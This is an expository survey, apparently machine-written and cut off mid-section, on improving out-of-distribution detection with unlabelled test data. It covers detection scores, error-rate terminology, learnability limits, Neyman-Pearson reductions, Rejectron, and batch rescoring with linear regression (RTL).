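# Using unlabelled test data to improve out-of-distribution detection

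## What out-of-distribution detection is, and where unlabelled test data enters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the distribution the model is meant to handle are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are outliers. In most benchmarks, the outliers are images or texts of classes absent from training.

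Out-of-distribution detection is needed because an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes and no option for "none of these". Its last step, the softmax, turns one raw number per class (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one, so even a meaningless input gets a most likely class, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the same weakness can lead a medical system to give a confident diagnosis for a disease it has no class for.

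In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) studied a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", with an accuracy of 0.934 averaged over the classes. In an orchard, though, it will also receive photographs of flowers, other crops and objects that are not plants, and it will give each of them a leaf diagnosis.

A detector adds a score s(x) for each input x and a threshold τ to such a classifier. The score is higher for inputs that look more like outliers (some papers use the opposite sign). The detector flags x if s(x) exceeds τ and accepts it otherwise. Developers usually choose τ from ID data alone. For instance, they might score 1,000 held-out leaf photographs and set τ so that 950 of them fall below it. This requires no outliers, but it only determines how many leaves the detector will flag, so developers still don't know how many flowers it will accept.

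In the standard setup, the score and the threshold stay fixed after deployment. But the unlabelled photographs that the detector receives from then on include the outliers it has to catch.

### Two kinds of error, and a misleading name

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of outliers that it accepts, and the detection rate is the share that it flags. Most papers report FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". This term is easy to misread because the positive class is ID in much of the OOD literature, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), while most readers take a positive to mean an alarm.

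| Input | Verdict | Name with ID as positive | Plain name of the rate | Value at FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | accepted | true positive | share of ID accepted | 95% |
| ID | flagged | false negative | false-alarm rate | 5% |
| Outlier | accepted | false positive | miss rate | FPR95 itself |
| Outlier | flagged | true negative | detection rate | 100% − FPR95 |

FPR95 is therefore a miss rate. The name confuses specialists too. Lu and colleagues correctly define the measure as the share of outliers taken for ID, but link it to "false alarms" in the same sentence. Most of the other preprints use FPR for missed outliers, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) uses it for ID inputs wrongly flagged, each of which someone has to review.

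By the usual convention, Shah's softmax-based detector had an FPR95 of 1.000 on flowers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of leaves, the detector also accepted practically every flower.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores above a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, provided the sign of the score is reversed along with the classes. Shah's softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.415 on flowers, which is worse than chance, because it tended to give flowers lower outlier scores than leaves.

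Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, but the share of wrong flags a reviewer sees does. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 33% miss rate, a detector given 10,000 inputs, 1,000 of them outliers, flags 670 outliers and 450 ID inputs, so 40% of its flags are wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are outliers, it flags 67 outliers and 495 ID inputs, and 88% of its flags are wrong. The expected share of flagged inputs that are ID is the false discovery rate (FDR), and controlling it requires some information about the outlier rate.

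### Three common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability with its sign reversed: s(x) = −max p_c(x), where p_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline after observing that classifiers, though often overconfident on outliers, tend to give them somewhat lower top probabilities than they give correctly classified ID inputs.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy, which they compute from the logits f_c(x) directly:

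E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(f_c(x)/T)

The sum runs over all classes and T is a temperature, often 1. ID inputs tend to have low energy, so s(x) = E(x). The softmax discards the overall size of the logits. With T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For ID inputs the largest logit tends to be high, which partly cancels the low energy. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

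Averaged over six outlier datasets, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on two of the six datasets it fell. The two measures can differ this much because FPR95 depends on a single point on the ROC curve.

A third option is to score an input by its distance from the training data in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the vector of features that the network computes just before its logits, scale it to length one, and measure the distance to the k-th nearest training vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A large distance suggests an outlier. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the average FPR95 over five outlier datasets was 29.15%, compared with 38.02% for energy and 57.67% for softmax. Energy missed fewer outliers on two of the five, LSUN and Places365,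 which are both collections of scene photographs.

None of the scores works reliably across datasets. When Shah replaced softmax with energy on the apple-leaf classifier, without retraining, AUROC on flowers fell from 0.415 to 0.404. The scores matter for what follows mainly as starting points. A developer can train a network to raise or lower energy, and a detector can add new feature vectors to the store that the nearest-neighbour score uses.

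### The test data as a mixture

Most work on unlabelled test data rests on one simple model, which Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, take from Huber's work on contaminated data in statistics:

P_test = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

Each test input comes from the ID distribution P_in with probability 1 − π and from the outlier distribution P_out with probability π, the outlier rate. The developer's training data are samples from P_in. Both π and P_out are unknown, and nobody has a clean sample from P_out. The test inputs also have no labels showing which distribution they came from.

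The unlabelled test mixture alone does not determine π, the fraction of test inputs that are outliers. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of ID inputs and 12% of the test inputs. If the ID inputs have not changed since training, outliers must account for the excess, and 0.12 = 0.05(1 − π) + πd, where d is the fraction of outliers the detector catches. Both π and d are unknown. If the detector catches every outlier, π is about 7%, and if it catches half of them, π is about 16%. If the ID inputs have drifted so that 12% of them now exceed the threshold, there may be no outliers at all.

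Experimenters choose very different values of π. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) is typical of one group in using 0.1 by default, because most deployed data would remain ID. Shah trained on a mixture that was about half outliers. Balachandran tests values from 0.01 to 0.5 and also varies the order of arrival, since outliers in production often come in bursts. A method that works at 0.5 may not work at 0.01, where there are about a hundred ID inputs, some of them odd, for each outlier.

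### Where knowledge of the outliers can come from

Methods differ in what they know about outliers before they give a verdict. There are four cases:

- Nothing. The detector relies on ID data alone, as the three scores above do. This has provable limits, because without some restriction on what the outliers may be, detection is not learnable.
- Outliers collected in advance. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a penalty to the classifier's training that, in the softmax version, pushes its predictions on auxiliary images towards equal probability for every class. These images are disjoint from the outliers in the test, so the method depends on the lesson carrying over.
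- An unlabelled mixture gathered before retraining. A deployed classifier accumulates such data almost for free. The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, called WOODS, trains the detector to accept as little of the mixture as possible while keeping both false alarms on known ID data and classification errors below set limits.
- The test data itself. The detector draws on the same inputs that it has to judge.

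An unlabelled mixture collected earlier helps with later inputs only to the extent that the later outliers resemble those in the mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore test both a stationary setting, where the two outlier distributions are the same, and a non-stationary one, where they differ. Learning directly from the test data avoids this mismatch, but the detector then learns from the same unlabelled inputs it must classify.

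Shah's results on flowers show the effect of losing outlier labels, but they don't test the main argument for using deployment data, which is that it resembles the inputs the detector will receive. WOODS, which used an unlabelled mixture, reached an AUROC of 0.762. Outlier Exposure reached 0.826, and fine-tuning the energy on the same auxiliary images reached 0.952. A detector that used no outlier data and replaced the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs also did better than WOODS, at 0.794. The outliers in the WOODS mixture were the same auxiliary images the other methods used, but without labels. WOODS therefore had less information, and it had no compensating advantage because the mixture contained no flowers.

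### Batch or online, threshold or score

Conventional detectors score each input independently. Lu and colleagues use the term "test-time adaptive" only for methods in which test inputs share information. This can happen in two ways. In batch use, the detector scores a set of inputs together, so each score may depend on the other inputs. In online updating, the detector changes as inputs arrive, so earlier inputs affect how it scores later ones.

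In the orchard example, sixty photographs of the same kind of flower may each look only slightly unusual, but together they form a dense cluster with no counterpart among the training leaves. Inspecting the photographs one at a time would not reveal this cluster. A batch method can use it, but can't give an answer until the batch is complete. An online method can answer at once, but without using later inputs. Its results can therefore depend on the order of the inputs, and a wrong guess about one input can stay in the detector's memory when it judges later ones. For test-time adaptation in general, *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) divides the settings more finely, into adaptation to an entire test set, adaptation to each small batch independently, and online adaptation, in which the model sees each batch once and carries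 over what it has learned.

Changing a detector's threshold has different effects from changing its score. Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses but leaves the ranking of the inputs, and hence AUROC, unchanged. That is the right fix when the ranking is good but the detector flags too many or too few inputs. It would not help Shah's softmax detector, which ranked the typical flower below the typical leaf. Improving the ranking requires a different score, whether by retraining the network, adding feature vectors to the store or comparing inputs with one another. Changing the score usually shifts its scale too, so the old threshold may no longer give the false-alarm rate the developer chose it for.

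### The difference from ordinary test-time adaptation

Updating a model on unlabelled test data is an established practice outside OOD detection, but the methods used there have a different aim and may not work for it. The survey of test-time adaptation by Liang and colleagues concerns classifiers whose inputs have changed, for example because the images come from a new camera or another hospital, while the classes stay the same. Every input still belongs to one of those classes, and adaptation should help the classifier identify which one.

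*Tent* (2020) introduced a standard method of this kind, which adjusts the network during testing to lower the entropy of its predictions, H = −Σ p_c log p_c. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability sits on one class. Lowering it may be sensible for a leaf under unfamiliar light, but it can do harm when the image is a flower. Suppose the leaf classifier gives a flower a probability of 0.6 for scab and 0.1 for each of the four other classes, and an update moves these to 0.9 and 0.025. The entropy falls from 1.23 to 0.46 (with natural logarithms), which is an improvement under Tent's objective. But the softmax outlier score also falls, from −0.6 to −0.9, so the flower becomes harder to detect.

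*Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) describes the same gap more generally: work on online adaptation improves predictions at each step without analysing how the updates affect later OOD detection. An outlier detector has to learn from the test data which inputs to reject, while still accepting the leaf under unfamiliar light. Its pseudo-labels, the guesses it treats as true labels when it updates, therefore concern whether an input belongs to any known class.

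## When unlabelled test data can improve a detector

### What ID data alone cannot settle

A developer who has only ID data must choose an outlier score without knowing where the outliers will lie, and sometimes no amount of ID data can show which score is best. Suppose each input is a single number and ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outliers might cluster around 2 or around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using x as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.96 if they cluster around 2, but only about 0.04 if they cluster around −2, where −x is the good score. The training data are the same in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same score for both. It could compromise with |x|, which has an AUROC of about 0.93 in either case.

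Fang, Li and colleagues built a general theory of this difficulty in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their set-up, an algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and picks a detector from a fixed class H, such as all networks of a given architecture. The detector's risk is its average loss on the test mixture, where accepted outliers, flagged ID inputs and misclassified ID inputs all count as errors. A scenario consists of an ID distribution, an outlier distribution and an outlier rate. Detection is learnable over a set of scenarios if one algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk achievable in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every scenario in the set.

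When the outlier rate can take any value, learnability requires that for each pair of ID and outlier distributions, and for every π,

min R_π = (1 − π) · min R_in + π · min R_out

Here R_in and R_out are the risks on ID inputs and on outliers, R_π is their weighted average, and each minimum (strictly, infimum) is taken over H. The condition requires that H not force a trade-off between low risk on ID inputs and low risk on outliers. Overlap between the two distributions creates such a trade-off, because an input that could come from either should be accepted when outliers are rare and flagged when they are common, and ID data contain no information about how common outliers are.

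Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over the set of all scenarios for any H that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into accepted and flagged. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if H has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination), every input is flagged by at least one detector in H, and there is no limit to how many distinct inputs a detector in H can accept. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learnability. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They prove similar impossibility results for AUROC.

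If the scenarios contain only finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, one detector comes arbitrarily close to the best in H both on the ID inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues argue that detection can succeed on images when the outliers differ clearly from the ID images in content and style. But compatibility depends partly on the outliers, so a developer cannot confirm it from ID data.

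Whether OOD detection is learnable also depends on the definition of learnability. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice across all cases, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This makes the theory less discouraging for detectors trained on ID data, but a few hundred unlabelled test inputs would probably show whether the outliers in the example lie around 2 or −2, which a larger ID sample still would not.

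### Why the outlier rate drops out of the ranking

The test data are a mixture with an unknown outlier rate, which might seem to make them useless for learning what outliers look like. For ranking, however, the unknown rate does no harm. Write p_in, p_out and p_test for the densities of the ID inputs, the outliers and the test mixture. Dividing the mixture equation by p_in gives

p_test(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

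By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the ratio p_out/p_in is the best possible outlier score, meaning that flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most outliers for any given false-alarm rate. The developer has no sample from p_out and so cannot estimate this ratio directly. But the left-hand side involves only distributions for which samples exist, and it increases with p_out/p_in whenever π is above 0, so the two ratios rank all inputs identically. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) bases its method on this observation.

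With outliers around 2, the example gives these values:

| x | p_out/p_in | p_test/p_in, π = 0.5 | p_test/p_in, π = 0.1 | p_test/p_in, π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
| 1.645 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.138 |

The order is the same in every column, but the contrast shrinks as π falls. At π = 0.5, an input of 2 is about eight times as common in the test data as in the ID data. At π = 0.01, it is only 14% more common, a difference that can easily be missed in a modest sample.

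An ID-only detector that flags inputs where p_in is low is in effect using 1/p_in as its score. By the same formula, this is the best choice if p_out is constant wherever ID inputs occur. Scott and Blanchard point out that most work on novelty detection, the older name for this problem, makes that assumption without stating it. The score fails badly when outliers concentrate in a region where ID inputs are also common, because each outlier there looks normal on its own and only the group is unusual.

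In the example, an ID-only rule with a 5% false-alarm rate flags x when |x| exceeds 1.96. It spends half of its false alarms on the left tail, where there are no outliers, and it catches about 53% of the outliers. A developer who has learned from the test data that the outliers lie on the right can flag x above 1.645 instead. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the detection rate rises to about 76%. (Strictly, the best rule would stop flagging at about 3.7, because the outliers are too tightly clustered to reach much further, but this hardly changes the figures.)

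The two distributions come from *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which uses them to motivate a method called AdaODD. The paper moves the threshold from 1.96 to 1.35, which puts 91% of ID inputs and 90% of outliers on the correct side, and presents this as a large gain in detection for a small loss of ID accuracy. Detection rises by 37 percentage points between the two thresholds, but part of that gain comes from allowing more false alarms, now about 9%. An ID-only rule with the same false-alarm rate would flag |x| above about 1.70 and catch 72% of the outliers. Using the test data therefore improves detection by about 18 percentage points at that rate, and by 23 points at a 5% rate.

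Unlike controlling the false discovery rate, applying these rules doesn't require knowing π, because the developer can choose a false-alarm rate and then set the threshold from ID data alone.

### Turning the ratio into a classification problem

Scott and Blanchard show that the method works without density estimates, which are hard to obtain for images. It is enough to train a classifier to tell the ID sample from the unlabelled sample, with a cap on the share of ID inputs it may flag. Minimising one error rate under a limit on the other is called Neyman-Pearson classification, and any algorithm for it will do. This works even if most of the unlabelled sample consists of ID inputs, which no classifier can distinguish from the ID sample. The only way to flag more of the unlabelled sample without also flagging more ID inputs is to flag more outliers. WOODS applies the same principle to neural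 networks.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, worked out what an imperfect classifier costs. Let F be a detector's false-alarm rate, M its miss rate and A the share of unlabelled inputs that it accepts. The accepted inputs are missed outliers and correctly accepted ID inputs, so

A = πM + (1 − π)(1 − F)

Suppose the cap on false alarms is α, and let M* be the lowest miss rate that any available detector can achieve under it. Under a mild assumption, a detector that attains M* uses the whole allowance, so it accepts a share A* = πM* + (1 − π)(1 − α) of the unlabelled inputs, and this is the lowest share possible under the cap. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

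M − M* = [(A − A*) + (1 − π)(F − α)] / π

The excess miss rate is the excess error on the unlabelled sample plus (1 − π) times the excess false-alarm rate, all divided by π. If both of these excess errors are zero, the detector is optimal whatever π is. If both are 0.005, the excess miss rate is 0.015 at π = 0.5 and 0.095 at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01 it is about 1.0, so a detector with errors of that size could miss nearly every outlier.

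An error of 0.005 is only about one standard error for a 5% flag rate measured on 1,900 inputs. To get the same assurance at π = 0.01 as at π = 0.1, both errors have to be about ten times smaller, which takes about a hundred times as many inputs, or 190,000. These figures are for a single fixed detector, and searching through many candidates takes more data.

For detectors chosen from a class of VC dimension V, Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the excess miss rate is at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π. Here n is the number of unlabelled inputs, m is the number of ID inputs, and ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k). The bound holds for any outlier distribution, even one that overlaps with the ID inputs, because it compares the detector with the best one achievable under the false-alarm cap rather than a perfect one. Without unlabelled data there is no such guarantee,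 and an ID-only detector can do arbitrarily badly. By contrast, when a classifier already has labelled examples of both classes, extra unlabelled data typically improve the theoretical guarantees only slightly, if at all.

The factor 1/π is a real obstacle in practice, as the experiments of Blanchard and colleagues show. They took 18 standard classification data sets and treated one class as ID and the other as outliers. Half of the test data served as the unlabelled sample, with π set to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, and the other half was for evaluation. Minimising the number of errors directly was computationally infeasible, so they used a simpler method that estimates both densities and takes their ratio. The ID-only detector used the ID density alone. These are the AUROCs for four of the data sets:

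| Data set (number of features) | ID only | π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana (2) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| heart (13) | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| waveform (21) | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| splice (60) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

At π = 0.5, unlabelled data helped on most data sets, and on splice they turned a detector that was worse than chance into a good one. Among the five methods compared, the reduction had an average rank of 1.94 (1 is best), against 4.28 for the ID-only detector. The results were much less favourable at lower rates. At π = 0.1, the ID-only detector ranked better than the reduction, at 2.83 against 4.00, although this difference falls just short of the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

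The number of features also mattered. At π = 0.1, the reduction raised AUROC on seven of the eleven data sets with 18 or more features and on none of the seven with fewer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption of evenly spread outliers breaks down as the dimension grows, which would favour using unlabelled data for images and text. The samples were also small. In the smallest data sets at π = 0.1, the unlabelled half contained fewer than ten outliers. The experiments show that the reduction can make a detector worse when outliers are few, but they do not establish a minimum outlier rate, because a deployed system could collect many more outliers.

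### Conditions for a gain, and what happens without them

The reduction works only if the in-distribution inputs have not changed since training, the unlabelled sample contains enough outliers, and later outliers resemble those in the sample.

If the ID inputs have drifted, so that their density in the test data is now q_in, the ratio becomes

p_test(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) · q_in(x) / p_in(x) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

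The first term is no longer constant, and the classifier will flag any inputs that have become more common, whatever the reason. Suppose there are no outliers and the ID inputs have moved from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1). The ratio now rises with x, so a detector that learns from the test data will flag x above 1.645, exactly as it would with outliers around 2. It will flag 12.6% of the current ID inputs, compared with 7.9% for the ID-only rule, so in this case learning from the test data makes the effect of the drift worse. A later section proves that drift and outliers can look identical in unlabelled data.

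The benefit of unlabelled data depends on later outliers resembling those in the sample. If the sample contains outliers around 2 but later ones lie around −2, the rule x > 1.645 catches practically none of the later ones, while the ID-only rule |x| > 1.96 still catches 53%. An ID-only detector spreads its false alarms over all directions, which is wasteful when the outliers are predictable but gives some protection when they are not. Batch use largely avoids the problem. Blanchard and colleagues also tested this setting and obtained better results than with separate evaluation data, but they attributed the difference mainly to having twice as much unlabelled data.

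When the unlabelled sample contains no outliers (π = 0), the classifier has to separate two samples from the same distribution. Across the 18 data sets, AUROC was then between 0.43 and 0.59, which is close to guessing (last column of the table). The cap on false alarms still works because it depends only on ID data. The detector therefore seems to behave normally, flagging about the intended share of inputs, but it has lost most of its ability to catch outliers that appear later.

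To protect against this, Scott and Blanchard add a small proportion p of artificial points, spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur, to the unlabelled sample. If the sample contains no real outliers, the classifier learns to separate ID inputs from the artificial points and so behaves like an ID-only detector. If the sample contains many real outliers, they outweigh the artificial points.

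Choosing p is difficult. At π = 0, the two errors are divided by p, so errors of 0.005 give an excess miss rate (measured on evenly spread outliers) of up to 0.095 with p = 0.1 and nearly 1 with p = 0.01. At π = 0.1, p counts as an additional error. The bound on the excess miss rate is then about 0.20 with p = 0.01, but it exceeds 1 with p = 0.1, which is too large to be useful. Neither value gives a useful bound in both cases, so the developer still needs either a lot of data or some idea of whether outliers are present.

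This hybrid performed better in the experiments than one would expect from the bounds. With half as many artificial points as unlabelled points, it had the best average rank of the five methods at both π = 0.1 and π = 0.2. On the heart data at π = 0, it reached an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.506 for the plain reduction and 0.793 for the ID-only detector. The hybrid looks like a better default than the plain reduction for a developer who expects few outliers.

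A developer can also test whether the sample contains outliers before using it. If the ID inputs have not changed, the equation for A implies that π is at least 1 − A/(1 − F) for any detector. In the earlier example, with flag rates of 12% and 5%, this bound is 7%. If the bound stays above zero after an allowance for sampling error, the developer can conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the sample contains outliers. No corresponding test can show that outliers are absent. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for continuous data no useful upper limit on π holds for all distributions, because outliers can resemble ID inputs arbitrarily closely. A bound of zero may therefore mean that there are no outliers, or only that the detector cannot distinguish them from ID inputs.

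### Guarantees that do not assume a mixture

All the results so far on unlabelled data assume that the test inputs are independent draws from a fixed mixture. Outliers that arrive in bursts violate this assumption, as does an adversary who picks inputs to fool the detector. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for a batch of arbitrary test inputs. The learner has labelled training examples from a distribution P and must learn a yes-or-no function f. It trains a classifier h, and then an adversary who knows f, P and h chooses the test inputs. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to classify and which to reject.

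The learner must be able to reject inputs, and it must see the test batch before choosing which ones to reject. Without the option to reject, it will fail on inputs far from the training data, where it has no basis for a prediction. If it fixes its rejections in advance, it will fail when the adversary finds one accepted input that h gets wrong and repeats it throughout the test set. Seeing the batch first lets the learner notice that the repeated input forms a suspicious cluster.

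The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for such clusters by searching the candidate classifiers for one that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. The training data can't be used to tell which of the two is right where they disagree, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ, then searches again among the rest. A second version, URejectron, doesn't use labels. It searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs, and developers can combine it with any separately trained model. In an experiment with handwritten letters, where the training set was all lower case and the test set mixed lower and upper case, URejectron rejected mostly capitals.

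For test inputs drawn from an arbitrary distribution Q, the guarantee bounds the sum of the share of inputs from P that the learner would reject and the share of test inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. The adversarial version is similar. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples each of training and test data, the sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. When training and test data share a distribution, the corresponding rate is d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, these rates are 0.01 and 0.0001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general.

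The guarantee can't set a fixed limit on the share of test inputs that the learner rejects, because a batch made up entirely of outliers should be rejected entirely. That share exceeds the rejection rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore controls misclassifications of ID inputs that have drifted, but not false alarms on them.

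The guarantee limits wrong answers, so an accepted outlier counts as an error only if h labels it incorrectly. It becomes a guarantee about outlier detection if f marks which inputs are outliers and every training example is a "no", a case that Goldwasser and colleagues mention as useful for anomaly detection. If h then answers "no" to everything, the error on the test inputs is the outlier rate π times the miss rate. A bound of 0.01 on that error limits the miss rate to 10% when π = 0.1, but does not limit it when π = 0.01. Rare outliers therefore remain a problem even without the mixture assumption.

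The result also assumes that f is the same in training and testing and belongs to the chosen class, so it does not cover inputs that could be either ID or outliers. If the best function in the class has an error of up to η on both distributions, errors and rejections on the order of √η are unavoidable. For η = 0.01, this is about 0.1.

Rejectron is computationally efficient if the developer has a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. URejectron needs a stronger subroutine that works on pairs of classifiers. These requirements are demanding, since Blanchard and colleagues found this kind of exact minimisation infeasible in their experiments. For neural networks, ordinary training can replace the subroutine, but then the proof no longer applies.

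Goldwasser and colleagues note that if a learner must instead answer one input at a time and the whole sequence may be arbitrary, it cannot learn even classes as simple as intervals on a line, despite immediate feedback. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder case, in which inputs come from a fixed distribution except for those an adversary inserts. The learner may abstain, and is not penalised for abstaining on inserted inputs. The paper bounds the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, the bound depends on the VC dimension, as it does without an adversary. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the paper gives a method for classes of VC dimension 1.

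The guarantee limits errors but not computing time, and it depends on the learner receiving the correct label after every input. A detector that updates itself on an unlabelled stream has only its own pseudo-labels to learn from.

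## Rescoring a batch without retraining the network

The reduction in the previous section requires training a new classifier on the unlabelled inputs. It takes less compute to leave the network unchanged, run it once over a batch of test inputs, and use the whole batch to recompute each input's score. Each input already has a base score, such as softmax or energy, but that score depends on that input alone and is sometimes badly wrong. Because a batch contains many inputs with similar features, combining their scores may partly cancel the errors.

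### Replacing each score with a linear prediction

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that common outlier scores follow a roughly linear trend in the network's features, and proposed using the trend in place of the scores. The version published at the CVPR conference in 2024, by Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calls the method RTL. It has three steps:

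1. Run the network on all n test inputs and record each input's feature vector z_i (the values just before the logits) and base score s_i.
2. Find the weights β that minimise Σ(s_i − z_iᵀβ)². The solution is β̂ = (ZᵀZ)†Zᵀs, where the rows of Z are the feature vectors, s is the list of base scores and † is the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists.
3. Replace each s_i with its fitted value z_iᵀβ̂.

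Rescoring requires no labels or training data, but the developer still needs ID inputs, scored with the same β̂, to set a threshold on the new scale.

Here is a toy batch of four leaves and two flowers, each described by a single feature. Both the feature and the score are measured relative to the batch average.

| Input | Feature z | Base score s | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | −2 | −2 | −2 |
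| Leaf B | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leaf C | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Leaf D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower E | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flower F | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Here Σzs = 16 and Σz² = 16, so β̂ = 1. The base scores put flower E below leaves B and D, so they rank six of the eight leaf-flower pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. The fitted scores rank all eight correctly. With one feature, the fitted scores order the inputs by that feature and the base scores only determine the direction, whereas with many features the base scores determine each feature's weight.

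The fitted direction can be wrong. If the base score of flower F were −4 instead of 4, Σzs would be −8 and β̂ would be −0.5. The base scores would have an AUROC of 0.25 and the fitted scores an AUROC of 0. Regression removes errors that are unrelated to the features, but it preserves or strengthens errors that correlate with them. It would therefore be a poor fix for Shah's softmax detector, which ranked flowers below leaves.

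### How much noise the fit removes

Suppose each base score is s_i = z_iᵀβ + ε_i, where z_iᵀβ is the ideal score and the errors ε_i are independent with mean 0 and variance ν². By a standard result on least squares, the fitted scores have an average error variance of ν²r/n, where r is the number of linearly independent features and n is the number of inputs. With 128 features and 12,000 inputs, the typical error shrinks to about a tenth of its original size. With 128 inputs or fewer, the regression can usually reproduce every base score exactly, so the scores don't change.

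Fan and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that the ideal score separates all ID inputs from all outliers by a margin of at least t, and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted scores then rank every outlier above every ID input if

t/ν > min{2√(2 log(n/δ)), 2√(2r log(2r/δ))}

This guarantee adds little to what the base scores already achieve. If t/ν exceeds 2√(2 log(n/δ)), then with the same probability no error exceeds half the margin, and the base scores already rank the inputs perfectly. The expression with r does not grow with n, but for δ = 0.05 it is smaller than this threshold only above about 320 inputs for r = 2, 86,000 for r = 3 and 16 billion for r = 5. Fan and colleagues argue that r is effectively small because two dimensions roughly describe the features of ImageNet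 (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and one of the outlier sets. The variance formula seems to explain the gains better, but it too assumes that errors are unrelated to the features.

A robust version, RTL++, keeps a few base scores far from the trend, such as very confident mistakes, from distorting the fit. It gives each input its own correction γ_i, so that s_i = z_iᵀβ + γ_i + ε_i, and adds a penalty λΣ|γ_i| to the halved squared error. The penalty sets most corrections to zero, and the large ones mark scores that the trend fits poorly. RTL++ then refits β on the p% of inputs with the smallest corrections and uses the new weights to score the whole batch.

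### Results on full test sets and on streams

Fan and colleagues tested each outlier dataset separately and averaged the results. In the CIFAR experiments, each test set contained 10,000 ID images and 2,000 outliers, so π was about 0.17. ODIN, one of the base scores, is a variant of softmax that slightly changes the image before scoring it.

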